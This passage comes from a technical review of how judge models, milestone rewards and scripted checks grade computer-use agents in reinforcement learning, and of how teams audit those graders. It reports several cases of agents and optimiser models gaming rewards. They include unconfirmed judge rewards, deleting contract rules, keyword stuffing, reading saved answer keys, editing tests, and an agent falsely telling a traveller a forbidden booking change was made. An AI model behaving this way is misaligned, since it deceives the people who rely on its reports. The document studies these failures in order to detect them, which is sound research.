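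As Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) note in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, shaping doesn't change which policy is best as long as the potential depends only on the state. It changes the timing of the agent's feedback, which can make learning faster. Shaping doesn't help plain GRPO with one total reward per attempt, because it adds the same amount to every total, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

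### Rewarding milestones

A good potential is hard to find because nobody knows exactly how close each screen is to success. Wang, Gooding and colleagues' method, MiRA, learns one from milestones. It uses the milestones to reward the agent during an attempt, whereas Li and colleagues' OS-Themis uses them to judge finished attempts. Wang, Gooding and colleagues designed MiRA this way because 42% to 49% of the failures they examined came from agents getting stuck partway, often repeating the same actions.

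Gemini 2.5 Pro first divides each task into subgoals and checks when successful attempts reach them. For a ten-step success on the dentist task, the agent might open the appointment at step 3, save it at step 6 and send the email at step 10. These steps get progress labels of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. MiRA fills in the steps between them evenly, so step 5 gets 0.56 and step 8 gets 0.83. A separate model, $P$, learns to predict these labels by minimising the squared error. The agent's reward is then

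$$r'_t = r_t + c\,\left[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right]$$

where $c$ sets the size of the milestone bonus and $r_t$ comes from WebRL's outcome model.

This resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't keep its guarantee, because the potential is an estimate that changes during training and the formula doesn't remove the bonus from an attempt that stops early. The damage is limited, since the total bonus can't be much more than $c$ however many steps the agent takes, and only a finished task earns the final reward. But on a task it can't complete, the agent may learn to reach the early milestones and stop.

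The subgoals are an imperfect test of success. In a test, 79% of the agent's attempts that reached every subgoal succeeded, but only 60% of the successful attempts had reached every subgoal. Agents sometimes found a valid route that skipped one. The share of subgoals reached was more useful as a measure of progress. It was higher for a randomly chosen successful attempt than for a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time.

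With MiRA, an agent based on Gemma 3 12B completed 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. The same model reached 30.9% after imitation alone and 35.1% with WebRL's method, about 13 tasks fewer than with MiRA. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained model, so this is fairly good evidence that milestones help, though MiRA also benefited from Gemini's knowledge of how to break down the tasks.

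MiRA keeps training its progress model on the agent's latest attempts, which addresses the problem of outdated labels. This is practical because a model does the labelling.

### The price of step labels

*OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark by Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, shows how much work it takes for people to label steps carefully. Its 67,264 labels cover 305 long tasks. For each step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer independently labelled the same attempt, and then the two compared their answers.

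Labelling OSWorld-Pro took more than 5,000 hours, or about 16 hours per task and four and a half minutes per label. Sun, Cheng and colleagues spent about 47 minutes on each attempt in their benchmark, where the main label was success or failure. At OSWorld-Pro's rate, labelling 10,000 attempts would take 160,000 hours.

Judge models are much cheaper, but they are better at some of these judgments than others. The best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% that people achieved. It was much worse at identifying whether a single step made progress, scoring 74.7 out of 100 on a measure where people scored 94.1. This is partly because progress can be ambiguous, as when an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug at the same time.

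Sol cost about 82 cents per attempt, so 800,000 attempts would cost roughly $650,000. The much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 5 cents per attempt and still judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly, but it scored only 52.8 on single steps. With current judges, rewarding completed subgoals is therefore cheaper and more reliable than rewarding every helpful click, but it requires sensible subgoals. In OSWorld-Pro, a model wrote the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them before labelling began.

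## What training against each kind of reward has produced

The most direct way to compare two rewards is to train the same agent on each and test the results. Few such experiments include scripted checks. OS-Themis and VAGEN, as Wan and colleagues point out, compare their judges only with other judges or with the untrained agent. Wan and colleagues trained agents on OSWorld tasks using rewards from either the benchmark's own scripts or one of three judges. They also ran the scripts on every training attempt, so they could measure how often a judge rewarded attempts that failed the scripted checks.

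### How SeekJudge works

Wan and colleagues' own judge, SeekJudge, separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. An experiment with 123 attempts suggests why this might help. Each attempt could be judged from a single screenshot, which a judge always received along with a varying number of others from the same attempt. As more screenshots were added, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. Noise images of the same size didn't have this effect, so the judge apparently became more lenient because of the additional real content rather than the longer input.

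SeekJudge therefore shows a model at most two screenshots at a time. One model with nine billion parameters plays four roles:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change.
- Ground identifies which element the agent clicked.
- Seek reads the resulting text timeline and decides what is still unclear.
- Analyze answers one question from Seek about one screenshot.

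For the dentist task, the timeline might record that the agent clicked "Send" and that the inbox appeared. Seek could then use Analyze to check the inbox screenshot for warnings. This process can continue for up to eight rounds.

The result is a graded reward. Seek rates the attempt on several scales, such as how much of the task is complete, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a trajectory score $S$. Seek also sorts each of the $N$ steps into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score $s_k$. Completing a subgoal scores 0.15 and falsely claiming success scores −0.15. The reward is

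$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k$$

Because the formula averages the step scores, an agent can't earn more simply by taking more steps.

A graded reward also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose eight ten-step attempts all fail and earn the same reward, except that one ends with a false claim and earns 0.03 less. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns that difference into an advantage of −2.65. The division would magnify a meaningless difference of 0.03 just as much.

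### Judges and scripts on the same tasks

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, separately on three groups of OSWorld tasks, which covered the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system. Each group had 12 to 24 training tasks and about as many separate test tasks. Every run lasted 75 training steps, with eight attempts per task. The agents attempted the test tasks three times after every 15 steps, and the test score is the average of all these evaluations.

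The other two judges were OS-Themis and CUAJudge, an earlier design that selects key screenshots and judges them together. All the success rates below come from OSWorld's scripts and are averages over the three groups of tasks.

| Training reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
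| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher on the test tasks than agents trained with scripts, and they were ahead in five of the six combinations of agent and software. Wan and colleagues describe SeekJudge as the first judge to match or surpass a benchmark's own scripts in this kind of training. "Match" is the safer claim, because the lead is smaller than its margin of error. They put the standard error of the lead at 1.15 points, but they estimated it from only three pairs of repeated runs, and allowing for that widens the 95% margin to about 3.7 points. The test also included only 58 tasks.

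Agents trained with scripts did best on the training tasks, where the checks that scored them were the same ones they had trained on, but little of this advantage carried over. UI-TARS succeeded on 46.6% of training attempts with scripts and 17.6% with OS-Themis, yet the two versions were almost equal on the test tasks. There were so few training tasks that the agents probably learned much more about those tasks than about the software in general.

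SeekJudge's lead may also come partly from its graded reward, since the scripts, CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Wan and colleagues tested this by training UI-TARS on Impress. The agent scored 38.8% on the test tasks when trained with the full version of SeekJudge, 35.9% with a yes-or-no version, and 33.6% with a graded version without step scores. It scored 33.5% with CUAJudge and 30.4% with the scripts. Single runs vary by about two points, so the yes-or-no version's 2.4-point lead over CUAJudge is uncertain.

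Another variant gave each step its own score instead of averaging the scores over the attempt. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered UI-TARS's test success by 10.0 points and raised Qwen3-VL's by 10.3. These opposite results on the same 12 test tasks suggest that chance affects test success there more than the estimated noise implies.

SeekJudge's reward isn't fully independent of scripts either. Wan and colleagues fitted its statistical model to about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's scripts. In one run on Impress, they instead used a version of the model fitted to other benchmarks, and test success was 36.5%, still well above the 30.4% from training with the scripts' rewards. But one of those benchmarks, OGRBench, also gets its labels from scripts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how SeekJudge would perform on software for which nobody has written checks.

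### Rewards that the scripts did not confirm

For Qwen3-VL, Wan and colleagues tracked the share of training attempts that each reward accepted and the share that passed the scripts. Both shares should rise together if the agent learns to do the tasks, but the share that the judge accepts should rise faster if the agent learns to exploit the judge.

| Training reward | Rise in accepted attempts | Rise in scripted success | Unconfirmed rise | Judge minus script, start | Judge minus script, end |
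|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

All figures are percentage points, averaged over the three groups of tasks. With CUAJudge, five sixths of the apparent improvement was unconfirmed. By the end, at least 17.7% of all attempts earned a reward from CUAJudge but would have failed the script. About 45% of attempts passed the scripts on average, so CUAJudge was probably accepting at least a third of the failures.

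OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but mainly because it rewarded so few attempts. At the start, its acceptance rate was 16.9 points lower than the scripts', so it was probably rejecting at least two in five real successes. The agent therefore had few false rewards to exploit but also few correct ones to learn from, and its success rate as measured by the scripts rose less than a third as much as it did when the scripts supplied the rewards. SeekJudge was a better compromise, since the scripts confirmed about 70% of its rise.

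Some unconfirmed rewards may have been deserved. Wan and colleagues had a person recheck 71 OGRBench attempts on which the scripts disagreed with a strong judge based on GPT-5.5. The person, who didn't know which verdict was which, sided with the judge on 48 of them, so the scripts were wrong on roughly 5% of the set's total of about 1,000 attempts. Script errors at that rate could account for much of SeekJudge's 4.2 points but only a small part of CUAJudge's 25.0.

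Wan and colleagues don't describe what the agents did to earn the unconfirmed rewards. It could have been false claims of success, half-finished tasks that looked complete, or something else.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B as a judge to reward a simulated robot arm for assembling a nut. Over five runs, the judged reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often marked the task as complete too early, for instance as soon as the robot had picked up the object. On another task, placing a can, it marked 26.1% of unfinished clips as complete. The researchers then had a model rewrite the judge's instruction using three demonstrations. On those demonstrations, the new instruction eliminated the false positives but also cut the share of finished clips that the judge recognised from 100% to 68.8%. Robots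 trained with the stricter judge succeeded much more often, even though it missed more successes.

### Reference pictures against scripts

Zhang and colleagues compared GSAR, the judge that uses a picture of the completed task, with AndroidWorld's scripts by training UI-TARS-7B-DPO with GRPO on 42 of the benchmark's 116 tasks and testing it on all 116. Its success rate was 26.7% (31 tasks) before training, 30.2% (35 tasks) after training with GSAR and 32.8% (38 tasks) after training with the scripts. GSAR produced a little over half of the scripts' improvement, but the difference between the two is only three tasks.

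The improvement may also have come entirely from tasks the agents had practised. Zhang and colleagues built another set of 86 tasks and trained agents on half of them. With GSAR, UI-TARS improved by 23.2 points on the training half but only 8.1 points on the whole set. If these figures come from the same evaluation, its success rate on the other half fell by about seven points, or three tasks. A second agent, GUI-Owl, improved by 18.6 points on the training half and 8.2 on the whole set, which implies a loss of about one task on the other half.

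The same experiments included StepCritic, an earlier judge that receives the current screen and the list of actions but no reference picture. When both designs used the Qwen3-VL-32B model, the published scores imply that StepCritic accepted about 95% of successes and 43% of failures, while GSAR accepted about 93% of successes and 9% of failures. In training, StepCritic rewarded failures too often, and agents trained with it did worse than those trained with GSAR.

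The scripts were also slower than GSAR in these runs, but running each one only once, at the end of an attempt, would probably remove most of the difference.

### OS-Themis on phones

On Android phones, Li and colleagues compared OS-Themis with SEAgent's trained judge and the "ZeroGUI" judge, which receives only the last two screenshots. Each run used the same 96 computer-generated tasks, with four attempts per task. AndroidWorld's scripts scored the final agents but supplied none of the training rewards.

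| Training reward | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI with Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis produced the best results for both agents, which seems to conflict with its weak results in Wan and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments used different software, and on the desktop tasks OS-Themis rejected a large share of successful attempts. Wan and colleagues' agents were also limited to 15 steps per training attempt, compared with 50 here.

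In a larger run, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,024 generated tasks, with OS-Themis based on Qwen3-VL-235B as the reward. The agent's AndroidWorld score rose from 45.3% to 55.6%. At OSWorld's rate of two hours per check, people would have needed about 2,000 hours to write checks for that many tasks. Li and colleagues didn't compare OS-Themis with another reward in this run, so it isn't known how much a script or a simpler judge would have achieved with the same tasks.

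Li and colleagues also collected 15,110 attempts and trained agents to imitate only those that a judge accepted. With OS-Themis as the judge, the 4B agent improved by 6.9 points and the 8B agent by 5.0, more than with the DigiRL or ZeroGUI judges. Imitating all the attempts made both agents worse.

### What 116 tasks can show

A score on AndroidWorld is subject to sampling error, because 116 tasks are a small sample of what people do on phones. For an agent with a true success rate $p$, the standard error is

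$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{116}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, this is 4.6 points, so the 95% margin is about nine points in either direction. The difference between two agents has a larger margin, since both scores are uncertain:

| Comparison on AndroidWorld | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GSAR and untrained UI-TARS | 3.5 | ±12 |
| Scripts and untrained UI-TARS | 6.1 | ±12 |
| Scripts and GSAR | 2.6 | ±12 |
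| OS-Themis and ZeroGUI, 4B agent | 5.2 | ±13 |
| OS-Themis and untrained 8B agent | 7.1 | ±13 |
| OS-Themis, 1,024 tasks, and untrained 4B agent | 10.3 | ±13 |

None of the differences is larger than its margin of error. This test is too strict because it assumes the agents attempted different tasks, when they attempted the same ones. A better test would compare how many tasks each agent gained and lost. The 10.3-point improvement from the 1,024-task run is a net gain of about 12 tasks. It would be statistically significant if the agent lost no more than about nine tasks that it could previously do. That is plausible, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

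The smaller differences are much less certain. UI-TARS's net gain of seven tasks with scripts would be significant only if it lost at most one task, and GSAR's net gain of four wouldn't be significant even if it lost none. Averaging several evaluations, as Li and colleagues seem to have done for at least some scores, reduces the error from randomness in an agent's behaviour but not the error from having so few tasks. It also doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

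OS-Themis had the highest score for both agents and with both of its underlying models, so it was probably the better reward on these tasks. The evidence is too weak to show how much better it was, or to establish that GSAR is worse than scripts.

Larger tests can give firmer results. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment with a customer-support agent and 507 test tasks. The reward came from checking the records the agent left behind. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the number of test tasks the agent passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The increase of 13.6 percentage points is far outside the 95% margin of about four points.

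In one task, a traveller wanted to change a hotel booking, but company policy required a manager's approval. Before training, the agent made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After training with a check of the final records as the reward, it left the booking and its payments unchanged in all 20. A judge that relied on the agent's closing message might have rewarded the earlier behaviour. However, the experiment compares the trained agent only with its untrained version, so it shows that a check of final records works as a reward, but not that it works better than a judge.

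### Stricter judging on real phones

vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that practised on hundreds of real phones. The phones had current apps, signed-in accounts and a live network, which are conditions where scripts are hard to write. A judge model provided the reward. On the lab's easier benchmark, live practice raised success from 74.9% to 82.0%, while reinforcement learning on recorded attempts left it at 73.9%.

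In another experiment, the lab changed how it judged the attempts. The old judge made one overall decision, and its rules let an attempt pass if it met any of several conditions. The new judge checked a list of separate conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and required all of them to hold. It also judged every attempt five times instead of once. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

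Under the old rules, an attempt at the dentist task might have passed because the calendar showed the appointment on Monday. The new rules would also require a screenshot of the email to Sam. That would help even if the judge gave the same verdict every time, whereas repeated judging helps only with random errors. The lab changed the rules and the judging at the same time, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

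vivo AI Lab concludes that more consistent judging can do more good than a better training algorithm. The experiment is only modest support for this. The benchmark has 150 tasks, so the improvement is about seven tasks, and the 95% margin for two independent scores is about ten points. Judge models also scored the benchmark. An attempt counted as a success only if all of them agreed, and experts decided the cases on which they split. If the judges used for training and testing shared a blind spot, an agent could exploit it in training and then receive credit for it in the test. The finished agent did reach 84.9% on AndroidWorld, where scripts do the scoring, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the new judging.

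The reward formula itself may have a loophole. It gives equal weight to progress and efficiency:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

Here $N_{\text{nec}}$ is the number of necessary subgoals, $N_{\text{done}}$ is the number the agent reached, and $T$ is the number of steps it took. Suppose the dentist task has three subgoals. An agent that completes all three in ten steps gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. An agent that reaches only the first and stops after two steps gets 0.17 + 0.75 = 0.92. Unless the lab caps the efficiency term, the formula gives a higher reward for stopping early. A perfectly accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is in how the formula uses the judge's answers.

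### Does offline accuracy predict the gain from training?

In some of these experiments, the judges that did better on recorded attempts also trained better agents. GSAR was more accurate offline than both StepCritic and a judge given the marked reference picture but no list of actions, and it trained better agents than either. SeekJudge scored higher than CUAJudge and OS-Themis on a measure that combines precision and recall, on all three of Wan and colleagues' offline benchmarks, and it also outperformed them in training.

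In Li and colleagues' results, the agent's improvement tracked the reward's accuracy less closely. On OGRBench, ZeroGUI with the 235B model was 79.6% accurate and OS-Themis with the 8B model was 79.3% accurate. Training with ZeroGUI improved the 4B agent by 0.8 points, while training with OS-Themis improved it by 5.6. Upgrading OS-Themis to the 235B model raised its accuracy to 88.0%, but the agent improved by only another 0.4 points.

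Sampling error could explain all of this, but so could the kind of mistakes the judges made. OGRBench covers several platforms, while the agents trained only on phones. On the benchmark's 188 Android attempts, the published scores imply that ZeroGUI accepted 90% of successes and 26% of failures, while OS-Themis with the smaller model accepted 79% and 7%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which would favour OS-Themis in training because accepting a failure tends to do more harm than rejecting a success.

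A low false-positive rate on a benchmark does not guarantee a reliable reward during training either. With GPT-5-mini as its model, CUAJudge had a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 78.0% on OGRBench, so it accepted about 8% of failures, compared with about 14% for SeekJudge. Yet CUAJudge's unconfirmed rise during training was six times as large as SeekJudge's. This comparison assumes that CUAJudge performed about as well in the training runs as on the benchmark, which may not hold if the runs used a weaker model.

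Testing CUAJudge on the agent's own attempts before training wouldn't have revealed the problem either. At the start of the runs, its acceptance rate was 7.4 points lower than the scripts', so it would have looked rather strict. Its leniency appeared only after the agent had trained on its judgments for some time.

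## Auditing, combining and monitoring graders in a training run

A grader's errors can grow during a run, as CUAJudge's did, so a team needs to measure them before the run and keep measuring them as the agent changes. It also needs a second source of verdicts that is not used in the reward.

### Auditing acceptances and rejections

Suppose the untrained agent makes 1,000 attempts at the training tasks and the grader accepts 300 of them. People label 100 randomly chosen acceptances and 100 randomly chosen rejections. They find that 20 of the acceptances were failures and 5 of the rejections were successes. Scaled up to all 1,000 attempts, this gives:

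| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 240 | 35 | 275 |
| Real failures | 60 | 665 | 725 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Recall is 240/275, or 87%, and the false-positive rate α is 60/725, or about 8%. Both estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the share of wrong acceptances is 13% to 29%, which alone would put α between about 6% and 12%. The share of wrong rejections could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Across 700 rejections, that range means recall could be anywhere from 75% to 94%.

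Labelling only the accepted attempts would give the precision, which is 80%, but not the false-positive rate, α. This is the share of all failures that the grader accepts, and most failures are among the rejected attempts. Another grader might also have a precision of 80% but accept 800 of 1,000 attempts by a stronger agent. If 5% of the 200 attempts it rejects are successes, it has accepted 160 failures and rejected 190, so its α is 160/350, or 46%.

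An audit that finds no false positives can also mislead. If the true α is 3%, a sample of 100 failures will contain no false positives about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and the grader's recall is 80%, an α of 3% would send a quarter of all rewards to failures. Ruling out an α above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures with no false positives.

Annotators should inspect the software's final state where they can and label each attempt before they see the grader's verdict. Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed many labels after reading a verifier's reasons, nearly always to match the verifier's verdict.

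The labels need checking as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a second model to raise the second model's score on contract reviews. A bug in the program that loaded the human labels had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. The second model lost points when it correctly reported missing tax clauses, so the first model deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

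Every attempt at an impossible task is a failure, so nobody has to label it. For example, a team could ask the agent to move the dentist appointment in a calendar that it has no permission to edit. Any attempt the grader accepts is then a false positive. In Wahi's tests, one of 47 contract cases was accidentally impossible because its answer key treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that had found saved answer keys on the machine passed all 47 cases, including that one. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. Impossible tasks measure only some kinds of error, though. The calendar task can't test whether the grader would accept an appointment moved to the wrong Monday, because the agent can't move it at all.

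An audit of scripted checks needs deliberate attacks as well as a random sample. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task. The paper also turns eight recurring flaws into a checklist for benchmark designers.

### Which loophole the agent will find first

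An average α doesn't show which mistakes will matter in training. A judge might accept every attempt that ends in some strange way, but this does no harm if the agent never ends an attempt like that. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the agent produces a type of failure by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result exposure. For a failure type $f$, the expected number of false rewards per training step is

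$$E_f = N\,b_f\,\alpha_f$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per step, $b_f$ is the share of attempts that fail in this way, and $\alpha_f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on them.

Here is how this might look for the dentist task and others like it, with 256 attempts per step and invented rates:

| Failure | Share of attempts | Judge accepts | False rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the email as a draft and says it was sent | 6% | 50% | 7.7 |
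| Writes to Samira instead of Sam | 2% | 80% | 4.1 |
| Deletes the appointment and says it was moved | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |

The judge is worst at recognising the deleted appointment, but the agent would probably learn to leave drafts first.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with GRPO and used seven judge models as graders. Before this training, they mixed 14 known tricks into the model's fine-tuning data in varying amounts. One trick was to answer with only an opening brace, and another was to write only "Thought process:". The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Using the judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified that trick in six runs, and using the model's habits alone would have identified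 it in two.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers can be a mistake. In one comparison, a judge that was 97.9% accurate on such answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exposure predicts only which loophole spreads first. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. This agrees with the earlier toy example, in which training eventually favoured the behaviour the grader accepted most.

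Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. On these, a false acceptance is often the only reward in its group, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. A task that is impossible by mistake is the extreme case, because every reward it gives is false. Teams should therefore reserve deliberately impossible tasks for testing and remove accidentally impossible ones from the training set.

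These results may not carry over to interface agents. The tricks were short strings that Lyu and colleagues already knew about, and they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses before fine-tuning. Runs without the added tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Leaving an email unsent is a much more common failure, so a team could measure its frequency more easily. But an interface agent can fail in many ways that nobody has thought to list.

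### How often current models cheat

A team's exposure to reward hacking depends partly on the model it starts with. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

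The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, but the exact figures depend heavily on the 25 scenarios used. Repeating each scenario many times gives a precise rate for those scenarios but much less information about others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, where the models could skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. Rates of such behavior ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By contrast, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that some leading models cheated in most cases on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks.

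NIST also reports that more capable models generally cheated more on those impossible tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed results on this across recent studies, so a team can't assume that a stronger model will cheat either more or less.

A low cheating rate in a finished model also doesn't mean that further training is safe, because, as Rogero notes, successful cheating during training reinforces the habit. If a model used one particular hack in 0.8% of attempts and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, a step with 256 attempts would contain about 1.8 false rewards. At 4.1%, it would contain more than nine. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the lowest exposure at which a hack took hold was 1.9. The comparison is rough, because Gray Swan's rates cover many kinds of cheating while exposure applies to only one.

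### Combining several verdicts

A team with an unreliable judge can collect several verdicts on each attempt. A unanimous rule accepts the attempt only if every verdict is "success", a majority rule requires more than half, and an any-vote rule requires one.

The table shows the effect of three verdicts when each has a recall of 80% and an α of 10%, and the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts. In the "independent" columns, the judges err independently. In the "shared" columns, 5% of failures fool every judge, and the remaining errors are independent.

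| Rule | Recall | α, independent | Precision, independent | α, shared | Precision, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 80% | 10% | 47% | 10% | 47% |
| Unanimous | 51% | 0.1% | 98% | 5.0% | 53% |
| Majority | 90% | 2.8% | 78% | 5.8% | 63% |
| Any vote | 99% | 27% | 29% | 19% | 36% |

The unanimous rule is by far the most precise when the judges' errors are independent. If they share errors, the majority rule is more precise, because the unanimous rule can't remove failures that all the judges mistake for successes, and it still rejects about half of the real successes. A team should therefore measure how often its judges are wrong on the same attempts before it chooses a rule.

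Li and colleagues tried all three rules with OS-Themis and a growing number of models. Under the unanimous rule, precision rose and then levelled off while recall fell steadily. They recommend this rule where false positives do a lot of harm, such as when selecting attempts for an agent to imitate. The majority rule was the most stable, but its recall dropped whenever the number of models was even. With four votes, "more than half" means three, which is stricter than two out of three. In the independent example, recall would fall from 90% with three votes to 82% with four, then rise to 94% with five.

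Graders that use different evidence, such as a script that reads the outbox and a judge that reads the message, are less likely to make the same mistakes. Wahi gives the mechanical checks a veto over the judge's approval. This works well for conditions that must always hold, such as leaving other appointments alone, but it would work badly for a rule like the earlier one that requires the exact text "10:00".

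### A plan for calendar, email and shopping tasks

A team wants to train an agent on 400 calendar tasks, 300 email tasks and 300 shopping tasks, with eight attempts at each. It controls the calendar and mail programs, but the shops are live websites whose data it can't read. A sensible plan might be:

- Scripts grade the calendar tasks. They compare the whole calendar before and after, so they also catch damage to other appointments.
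- For the email tasks, a script confirms that the message went to the right person, then passes the text to a judge model. The judge decides whether the message says what the user wanted. It doesn't have to guess from a screenshot whether the email left the outbox.
- A judge model grades the shopping tasks from the recording. The tasks end with an item in the cart, so no attempt buys anything.

The numbers below are assumptions that the team would replace with the results of its audit. Each row covers one pass through the tasks.

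| Tasks | Agent's success rate | Recall | α | True rewards | False rewards | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 30% | 95% | 1% | 912 | 22 | 98% |
| Email | 20% | 85% | 5% | 408 | 96 | 81% |
| Shopping | 10% | 80% | 10% | 192 | 216 | 47% |
| All | 21% | 90% | 5% | 1,512 | 334 | 82% |

More than half of the shopping rewards go to failures, even though the overall precision of 82% looks acceptable. Shopping tasks produce about two thirds of all false rewards, so most of the labelling and repair work should go there.

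Using the majority verdict of three judges with partly shared errors, as in the previous table, would cut the false shopping rewards from 216 to 124 and raise precision to 63%. Over 100 passes, this would take 720,000 verdicts, or $7,200 at one cent each. The team could instead start with easier shopping tasks. If the agent succeeded on 30% of them, a single judge with the same error rates would have a precision of 77%.

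GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, so different tasks can have different graders, but every attempt within a group needs the same one. If a lenient judge graded four of a group's eight attempts and a strict script graded the others, the advantages would partly reflect which grader each attempt got.

The team should also hold back some scripts as an independent test. It could write complete checks for 50 email tasks and for 50 shopping tasks on shop copies that it controls. At OSWorld's rate of two hours per check, this would take 200 hours, plus the work of building the copies. The agent would attempt these tasks at regular intervals but never train on them, and both the script and the training grader would score every attempt. The calendar tasks already use scripts for their reward, so a judge or a person should give the second score there. People should also check a sample of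 attempts on the live shops, which may differ from the copies.

One result from coding suggests that held-back checks can add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. A judge model detected clear cases very well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly. But a judge can read such cheating directly in the program, whereas an interface agent's recording may not show the outbox at all. A script that checks the outbox therefore has an advantage that held-out tests lacked in the coding tasks.

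### Tracking two verdicts during training

During the run, the team compares the two success rates on the held-back tasks, as Wan and colleagues did with SeekJudge on training attempts. If the judge accepts 50% of attempts and the scripts accept 40%, the gap is 10 points. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the share of attempts that only the judge accepts, $c$ is the share that only the script accepts, and $n$ is the number of attempts. With $b$ = 14%, $c$ = 4% and 400 attempts, the 95% margin is about four points either way. With 64 attempts it is about ten. The real margins are somewhat larger, because several attempts at the same task tend to have similar results.

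This helps explain why validation results swung noticeably between checkpoints in Li and colleagues' training runs. They used 64 validation tasks, scoring some with scripts and others with OS-Themis, and they attribute the swings partly to the small number of tasks. Because each task had only one grader, the results also can't show how often the two graders disagree about the same attempt.

The team should also record $b$ and $c$ separately, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the gap.

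In an example from Wahi, the optimiser exploited a judge's bias towards certain keywords by instructing the reviewing model to begin every explanation with a block of them. The judge's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding faults in contracts.

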